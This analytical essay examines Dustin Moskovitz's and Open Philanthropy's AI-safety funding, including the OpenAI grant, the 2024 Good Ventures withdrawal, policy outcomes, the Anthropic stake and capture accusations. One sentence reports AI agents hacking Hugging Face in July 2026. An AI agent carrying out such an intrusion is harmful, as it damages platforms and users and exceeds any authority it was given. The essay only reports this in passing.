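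### Scrutiny and the OpenAI grant

Moskovitz faced different complaints on the EA Forum, where most members share his concern about AI and many receive his money or would like to. Unlike Sacks, who worries that the effective altruism movement has too much power over the country, they worry about Moskovitz having too much power over the movement.

Some critics complained that nobody scrutinises Open Philanthropy. In an undated comment, Moskovitz pointed out that people often say this while scrutinising it. He had a point, since the forum contains years of detailed criticism of the organisation. But forum members cannot replace a board member or redirect a grant, and many depend on Open Philanthropy for funding.

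Moskovitz discussed a proposal to audit his finances in another comment, written after OpenAI's board tried and failed to remove Sam Altman in November 2023. The collapse of Bankman-Fried's company FTX a year earlier had shown the risk to a movement of relying on a donor whose wealth it did not understand. Moskovitz, whose Facebook fortune is easy to explain, joked that if another major donor turned up with "a more mysterious financial background than mine", the movement should press that person to accept an audit. More seriously, he doubted that the next scandal would resemble the last one, and predicted that effective altruists would again fail to spot it in time. He wrote that removing a powerful person is very hard without clear proof of wrongdoing, and gave Altman and Musk as examples. This view of how little scrutiny can achieve weakens his joke about how much of it Open Philanthropy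 gets.

Moskovitz gave his most detailed answer about the $30 million grant to OpenAI, which some effective altruists think helped create a company that later sped up the AI race. He reread messages from 2016 and talked to Holden Karnofsky, who had joined OpenAI's board in connection with the grant. He concluded that there was effectively no chance OpenAI would have failed to start without the grant. He thought it more likely that OpenAI would have run short of money earlier and brought forward its 2019 fundraising and the creation of its for-profit company, or that its first donors, including Musk, would have given more.

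Other participants thought the grant might have kept OpenAI going until it had the impressive model that later attracted $1 billion. Moskovitz answered that without the grant OpenAI would have needed to find only another $30 million, at any valuation, and could have raised that with a much less impressive model. He remembered Altman's invitation to take part as relaxed, with no sign that the company was desperate.

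His argument is plausible, but if the money made little difference to OpenAI's survival, then the main thing Open Philanthropy gained was a seat on the board. Moskovitz said that Karnofsky used the seat to make the company's leaders spend time on safety and governance, and that legal reasons might limit what anyone could disclose. He hoped the grant had slowed the race slightly. Influence was therefore a large part of the grant's value, which matters for the wider dispute.

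### The 2024 withdrawal and the question of control

In June 2024 Moskovitz and Tuna used their power as donors in an unusually visible way when Good Ventures announced that it would leave "a handful of sub-causes" and would not expand into new causes in the near term. The exits came to less than 5 per cent of its annual grantmaking and less than 10 per cent of any one field. Good Ventures said it made the decision because rapid expansion had taken too much of its leaders' time and energy, and that the decision did not reflect the value of the grantees' work.

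The announcement did not list the sub-causes, but effective altruists soon identified several, including the welfare of wild animals and of invertebrates such as farmed shrimp, and research on whether AI systems could deserve moral consideration. Some work on AI was also affected. In *An update from Good Ventures*, posted on the EA Forum on 14 June, Berger (2024) apologised to the grantees and said his staff would face more constraints. He called such heavy reliance on one funder a structural risk, especially for work on global catastrophic risks, the part of the portfolio that includes AI.

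Moskovitz spent hours answering questions under that post. He objected when people reduced his reasons to public relations. He wrote that every cause took some of his attention, and that a cause he was not convinced by took more. He had deferred to the staff "for a really long time, until it became too much". He also mentioned his anxiety about retribution for the couple's national political work, work he described as arguably not part of EA at all. Sacks later treated the political work and EA as one thing when he complained about effective altruist billionaires who fund left-wing causes.

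Moskovitz's remark about what he would "fuel" came from a forum argument about the rationalists and had nothing to do with AI regulation. The rationalists are a community that overlaps with EA and tries to judge ideas separately from the people who hold them. Moskovitz thought this habit made room for offensive views, even at events that other people hosted. He wrote that he could not control which norms the EA community chose, "but I can control whether I fuel it".

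That sentence describes his power more accurately than the reply he gave Thompson sixteen months later. In that reply, he said he paid particular groups for particular work and was not answerable for the rest of the movement. In 2024 he had felt answerable for much more, including speakers his grantees invited, and he did not want to wake up to find somebody he loathed on a platform he had paid for.

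Moskovitz had also learned that critics would blame him even for grants he did not choose. He had once proposed giving a large sum to an independent body that would pick its own grantees, and colleagues told him this would not protect him. He accepted this because it had already happened in San Francisco. People there held him responsible for Chesa Boudin, a controversial district attorney, because of a 2019 grant for unrelated work to a group that later supported Boudin. Moskovitz had not even voted for him. The episode is a good reason not to trace every action of a grantee back to the donor, as some of the critics do. It also shows why a donor who expects to be blamed will want a say in what grantees do.

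In the 2024 thread, Moskovitz denied that he controlled the movement. He wrote that his "apparent power" came from the lack of other funders and "not from structural control". He had a single, non-controlling vote on Open Philanthropy's board and said he would happily enlarge the board or leave it, but he also wanted "agency over our grants".

He was right about his formal position, but that matters little in a field with one main donor. Good Ventures stated that it, not Open Philanthropy's staff, had made the decision to withdraw funding. Moskovitz could have left the board the next day and still declined to pay for shrimp welfare. As he said himself, his power would shrink only if other donors could replace him, and after the withdrawal they did so only in part. Rethink Priorities, a research group, found another funder for its insect work through 2026, but other projects on invertebrates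 and wild animals still lacked secure funding months later.

The effects went beyond the cancelled grants. Oliver Habryka, who runs the organisation behind LessWrong, argued that people would become afraid to pursue ideas the donors might dislike. Moskovitz had not intended this, but he trusted Habryka's sense of how people felt and accepted that his decisions had "a chilling effect". This is stronger evidence than a count of grants, because the donor himself agreed that people were adjusting to his preferences. But it comes from effective altruists, so it may not apply to Washington think tanks, many of which have other work and other funders.

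The clearest parallel in AI policy is Good Ventures' refusal to fund some right-of-center advocacy. One participant in the thread by lukeprog declined to criticise this because donors need not pay for work that conflicts with their values. That is fair to the donor, but when one foundation supplies so much of a field's money, its refusals also affect which political views are represented in the field. On 1 October 2025, nine days before Moskovitz spoke to Thompson, Open Philanthropy's staff reported that Good Ventures would now consider a wider range of right-of-center AI policy work, case by case. It was also willing again to consider funding research on the moral status of AI systems.

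## Whether the grants gave him control over AI policy

Moskovitz's claim that most of the regulatory work had "gotten nowhere" does not match what Open Philanthropy's chief executive had written a year earlier. In a 2024 blog post quoted by The Chronicle of Philanthropy, Berger said that without the organisation's AI grantees "policymakers would have been slower to act" after ChatGPT appeared. Moskovitz had a reason to play down the grants' influence, since he was talking to somebody who thought his money did harm, while Berger had a reason to play it up because he was reporting on what the money had achieved. What happened to the policies is better evidence than either man's account.

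### The fate of six policies

| Policy | What happened | Part played by Open Philanthropy or its grantees |
|---|---|---|
| Biden's executive order on AI | Biden signed it on 30 October 2023; Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025 | RAND helped to write it |
| Chip export controls on China | Began in October 2022 and outlasted Biden, though Trump loosened them for some chips | Moskovitz confirmed involvement; Ben Buchanan came from CSET |
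| AI diffusion rule | Biden issued it in January 2025; Trump's Commerce Department dropped it that May | Buchanan was a main architect |
| California's SB 1047 | The governor vetoed it on 29 September 2024 | The Center for AI Safety's political arm co-sponsored it |
| California's SB 53 | The governor signed it on 29 September 2025 | No direct role established |
| Ten-year moratorium on state AI laws | The Senate removed it from the budget bill on 1 July 2025, by 99 votes to 1 | No direct role established; Anthropic's chief executive opposed it |

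At the federal level, Moskovitz is mostly right. The executive order that RAND helped write lasted less than fifteen months, and Congress never passed the licensing system that worried many of Politico's sources.

Chips are the exception, as Moskovitz admitted. The Washington Examiner reports that the Trump administration "ultimately rescinded the rule restricting chip exports". That was the diffusion rule, which sorted countries into three tiers and capped chip sales to most of them. The older controls on China stayed in place, and they are probably the most lasting policy that people from Open Philanthropy's grantees helped to make.

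It is hard to say how much of that is due to the grants. Trump's first administration had already restricted chip sales to the Chinese company Huawei, and politicians in both parties wanted to go further, so the government might have imposed some version of the controls without anyone from CSET. Buchanan also pointed out to the Washington Examiner that both Biden and Trump had used the same staffing law to hire AI experts.

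Moskovitz's answer looks weakest in the case of California. When he was asked about a patchwork of state laws, he replied, "Can we have one first?" But California's governor had signed one, SB 53, eleven days earlier. It requires the largest AI developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents, and it protects whistleblowers.

It is unclear whether Moskovitz can take credit for SB 53. After vetoing SB 1047, the governor asked a group of experts for advice, and SB 53 drew on their report. One of the group's leaders was the president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, where Holden Karnofsky had gone to work on AI risk in 2024, but a shared workplace is weak evidence of influence over the bill.

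The moratorium vote is weak evidence for either side. The moratorium's opponents included Republican governors, state attorneys general and child-safety campaigners, and all but one senator voted to remove it. Crediting Moskovitz's grants with that result would require explaining why so many Republicans needed his grantees to persuade them.

The grants also buy influence outside legislation. When AI agents hacked the developer platform Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI brought in two outside groups to analyse the breach, including Redwood Research, a safety organisation that had received $36 million from Coefficient Giving the previous November. Berger told Smith that this kind of infrastructure "clearly would not exist without philanthropic support", and that regulators could later hire the people who work in it. Moskovitz did not address this influence over how a future regulator will think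 in his remark about failed regulation.

### Anthropic and private gain

Regulatory capture in the standard sense requires private gain. A donor who funds campaigns because he expects a catastrophe has not captured regulation in this sense, even if he is wrong or has far too much power. This version of the charge therefore depends on whether Moskovitz stood to gain privately through Anthropic.

Moskovitz invested in Anthropic in 2021. He also served as a board observer, who attends meetings without a vote, according to a New York Times article reproduced by Jacobine (2026), in *One of Anthropic’s Biggest I.P.O. Winners Feels a Bit Uneasy*. In early 2025 he and Tuna moved their shares into a nonprofit. Forbes and Coacci (2025), in *Meet the millennial Meta cofounder and ex-journalist wife*, both estimated the stake at $500 million. Tuna told Forbes that they wanted to put any large return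 back into philanthropy and to "dispel any perception of conflict of interest".

The transfer removes the simplest motive, since selling the shares will no longer make the couple richer. But Moskovitz still held the stake personally while Biden's officials wrote the executive order and the chip controls, and while California debated SB 1047. His spokesman had promised in 2023 that any returns would go to philanthropy, though this was a weaker commitment than transferring the shares.

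It also leaves his charities with an interest in Anthropic's success. The couple's spokesman, Mike Levine, would not tell the New York Times which nonprofit holds the shares. In a post on X, Bass (2026), a critic of the safety movement, claimed that the Good Ventures Foundation holds them, and that they are now worth more than $7.7 billion and make up most of its portfolio. He concluded that AI safety groups cannot let Anthropic fail, because its shares fund their work.

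Nobody has confirmed who holds the stake, but the amount is plausible. Investors valued Anthropic at $61.5 billion in March 2025, so $500 million would then have bought about 0.8 per cent of it. Nolan reported in *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (2026) that the company was worth about $1.76 trillion at the close of its first day on the stock market in November 2026, and later fell closer to $1 trillion. At $1 trillion, 0.8 per cent is $8 billion, minus some dilution from new shares. The claim that the stake is "most of the portfolio" is more doubtful. Forbes valued the foundation at roughly $10 billion in late 2025. If that figure included the stake, and the stake has since grown to $7.7 billion, it would be a little under half of the portfolio.

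Bass's main example, METR, which tests AI models for dangerous abilities, is weak. According to Oliver Habryka, METR had mostly tried to avoid Open Philanthropy's money because of such conflicts of interest. But the general worry does not depend on METR. The Next Web points out that if AI shares fall, so does the budget for checking AI companies. New donors may strengthen that link, since Smith describes Coefficient Giving as a favourite of Anthropic executives who are about to give away their fortunes. Berger told Smith, "We're definitely not the Anthropic Foundation."

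Coefficient Giving's *Conflict of Interest Policy* defines a conflict as one between "an individual's private interests" and that person's duties at the organisation. A charity that wants its shares in a company to rise does not fit this definition well, because its staff may have nothing to gain personally, but it may still treat that company leniently.

Karnofsky's position fits the definition better, because the policy also covers gains for family members, and he is married to Anthropic's president. Moving Moskovitz's shares did not address this or Karnofsky's other ties to AI companies. Karnofsky sat on OpenAI's board from 2017 to 2021, according to Fortune (2025). When he left Open Philanthropy's staff for Carnegie in 2024, he gave his marriage as one reason for making clear that he no longer oversaw grants, although he stayed on the board for the time being. Anthropic hired him within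 a year.

Moskovitz and his wife are much less likely to profit personally from OpenAI. Forbes reports that neither they nor their foundation owns a stake in the company.

The policies fit poorly with the theory that they were part of a scheme to enrich Anthropic. The company had not released a product when the chip controls began in October 2022, and those controls help every American laboratory against Chinese rivals. Anthropic also pushed to weaken SB 1047, which a group funded by Open Philanthropy was sponsoring. SB 53 fits the theory better, since Anthropic endorsed it.

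On the day Anthropic's shares began trading, Moskovitz told the New York Times that he and Tuna had invested "to promote safety, not racing", and that Anthropic and its competitors should slow down. This was easy to say, and he no longer owned the stake by then. But the nonprofit that holds it would probably lose a lot of money if the companies took his advice.

Sacks claimed that the fear itself is a commercial tactic. Albergotti thought Jack Clark and Dario Amodei were sincere. He also cited the commentator Liron Shapira, who agreed that Anthropic's employees are sincere but argued that the company still benefits from presenting safety as a problem. Moskovitz could likewise be sincere and still benefit, so his sincerity is a poor answer to the charge of bias, even though it is a good answer to the charge of fraud.

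### One network or many groups

Muehlhauser says his staff spend almost no time pressing for particular policies. By his account, they fund many groups that disagree with one another, sometimes advocating nearly opposite rules, and have funded people who doubt that AI could cause a catastrophe. He says they turn down the vast majority of the funding opportunities they see. He also wrote that groups he supports regularly propose rules that almost all the leading AI companies oppose, as well as some that the companies like.

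To back this up, he posted a colleague's list of staff and grantees who had criticised AI companies. Two of those listed were Vox journalists whose section Open Philanthropy had never funded, and he corrected the mistake. If the organisation's own staff can mistake people who share its worries for people it funds, outsiders mapping the network will do so more often.

#### Did it want a pause?

The hosts of *All-In* accused effective altruists, Open Philanthropy and Anthropic of wanting to pause AI development. Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer who follows AI closely and fears that it could kill everyone, replied in June 2025 that this was plainly false of Open Philanthropy, Anthropic and most effective altruists. He noted that a pause would damage or destroy Anthropic.

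The funding record supports Moskovitz. The 2023 letter that asked for a six-month halt came from the Future of Life Institute. He and Tuna helped to give the institute $1 million about a decade ago, a tiny fraction of what Buterin gave it. Tuna's comparison of AI with nuclear power, in Forbes, is an argument for building AI under supervision. She thinks better early rules might have prevented the accidents that led America to regulate the nuclear industry "out of existence".

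Still, "never sought a pause" needs a qualification. In 2024 Karnofsky described his work as designing a system in which companies watch for warning signs and promise in advance to have protections ready, or else to stop developing and deploying AI until they do. He had been working on this conditional pause for more than a year while at Open Philanthropy. Moskovitz now wants the whole industry to slow down. Mowshowitz was right that they had not sought an immediate halt, but Sacks had some basis for saying that people close to Open Philanthropy would stop AI in some circumstances.

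#### Complaints from the other direction

Some of the people most worried about AI think Open Philanthropy protects AI companies. On LessWrong, they complained that it was reluctant to fund anyone trying to stop those companies, and blamed its ties to Anthropic. Habryka listed many early AI safety researchers and organisations, including his own, that he thought could no longer get Open Philanthropy's money for the work they considered most important. In his view, it avoided anyone who might say something strange or embarrassing in public.

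Another participant had seen Open Philanthropy try to hold back people who wanted to warn policymakers bluntly, apparently because it thought they were too inexperienced. The participant also thought Open Philanthropy had pushed the field towards testing models and voluntary company safety policies because it trusted the companies too much. Both critics were outside Open Philanthropy, and Habryka said he was partly speculating.

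The Center for AI Safety, which organised the 2023 statement on extinction, got almost all its funding from Open Philanthropy. Yet the second critic doubted that the statement would have appeared if its organiser had been deeply embedded in Open Philanthropy's circle. So either the pressure to conform is weaker than the critics think, or it comes more from personal contact than from money.

These complaints are hard to reconcile with Sacks's story, since a secret campaign to stop AI would presumably fund the people trying to stop it. But they support a milder version, in which ambitious people drift towards work the funder will pay for without being told to. Muehlhauser's list of disagreements among grantees does not rule this out, because Open Philanthropy had already selected all of them.

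In late 2026, on the day of the share sale, more than 100 people protested outside Anthropic's headquarters to demand a ban on AI systems that build more powerful AI by themselves. One of them, Jacob Coxon, had quit the company in September over safety. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Nolan that Anthropic is "absolutely not the voice of the AI safety community", and that many researchers he knows think it is the company most likely to get everyone killed.

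Bass had already counted Coxon's resignation as a product of the network, in which fear of AI helps Anthropic grow. If praise for Anthropic and protests against it both count as proof of the network, it is hard to imagine what would count as evidence that the network doesn't exist.

### Polls, journalists and political money

According to Roytburg, Sacks offered as evidence that the money changed public opinion that 83 per cent of people in China think AI does more good than harm, compared with only 39 per cent in the United States.

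The figures match a 2024 survey by the polling company Ipsos, but its results for other countries make his explanation unlikely. The share was 40 per cent in Canada and 36 per cent in the Netherlands, but 80 per cent in Indonesia and 77 per cent in Thailand. Moskovitz's grants went mainly to American groups, yet Canadians and the Dutch are just as pessimistic as Americans. Ipsos also asked a similar question at the end of 2021, a year before ChatGPT, and found 78 per cent in China and 35 per cent in the United States, a gap of 43 points. The gap was 44 points in 2024, and Americans had become slightly more positive while the grants grew.

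China is an odd baseline. Its government controls the press, and Bass himself said that China "is keeping messaging tight". Ipsos warns that its Chinese respondents are more urban and better educated than the general population.

A different poll, by the Pew Research Center, gives Sacks more support. It found that the share of Americans who were more concerned than excited about AI rose from 37 per cent in 2021 to 50 per cent in 2025. Grants for advocacy and media rose over the same years, but so did the number of people who had used a chatbot, lost work to one or caught a student cheating with one. The poll cannot separate these causes. Showing that the grants changed opinion would require comparing people who saw the funded videos and articles with similar people who did not.

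Matthew Adelstein's argument that ordinary people's fears about AI differ from the billionaires' is mostly right. In 2025 about half of Americans told Pew that AI would make people worse at thinking creatively and at forming relationships, and 71 per cent told Reuters and Ipsos that they worried about too many people losing their jobs permanently. Open Philanthropy has mostly spent its money on other dangers. Tuna told The Chronicle of Philanthropy that bias and job losses deserve attention, but the organisation concentrates on what it considers the largest risks, such as an AI that designs a deadly new pathogen. The public shares some of the concern about extreme risks, however, as 61 per cent of Americans told Reuters and Ipsos in May 2023 that AI could threaten the future of humanity.

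The journalism grants are a more serious matter than the polls. Bass notes that The Verge, Science, the Los Angeles Times and TIME have published work from the Tarbell Center, which Open Philanthropy helps to fund. He calls the articles "AI Doom", but their appearance in those outlets does not show that a donor shaped them, since the outlets have their own editors. A fellowship can still affect which subjects a newsroom covers by paying for a reporter the newsroom would not otherwise have. Most readers will also not know who pays the author, which is the same problem that the Horizon fellows in Senate offices raise.

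Opponents of regulation also have a lot of money. Leading the Future, a super PAC (a committee that can spend unlimited sums on elections), backs candidates who want light rules for AI. It started in August 2025 with support from the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and reported raising $125 million by the end of that year. That is slightly more than Open Philanthropy's reported 2024 commitments to AI work other than technical research, and much of that Open Philanthropy money paid for training. Meta also spent about $24 million on federal lobbying in 2024, though that total covers all subjects, not just AI.

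Mowshowitz wrote that the industry massively outspends everyone who worries about AI. That is probably true of lobbying and elections, but doubtful for the wider debate over ideas. Open Philanthropy's AI spending in 2024 was several times what Meta spent on lobbying, and research and training can influence a debate for longer than an advertisement can.

Supporters of AI safeguards also spend money on elections. In February 2026, Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a group that supports candidates who favour such safeguards. Moskovitz is one of the country's biggest Democratic donors, and in 2016 he pledged $20 million to help defeat Trump. His donations to Democratic causes were not about AI, but they make it easy for a Republican official to treat his AI grants as partisan too.
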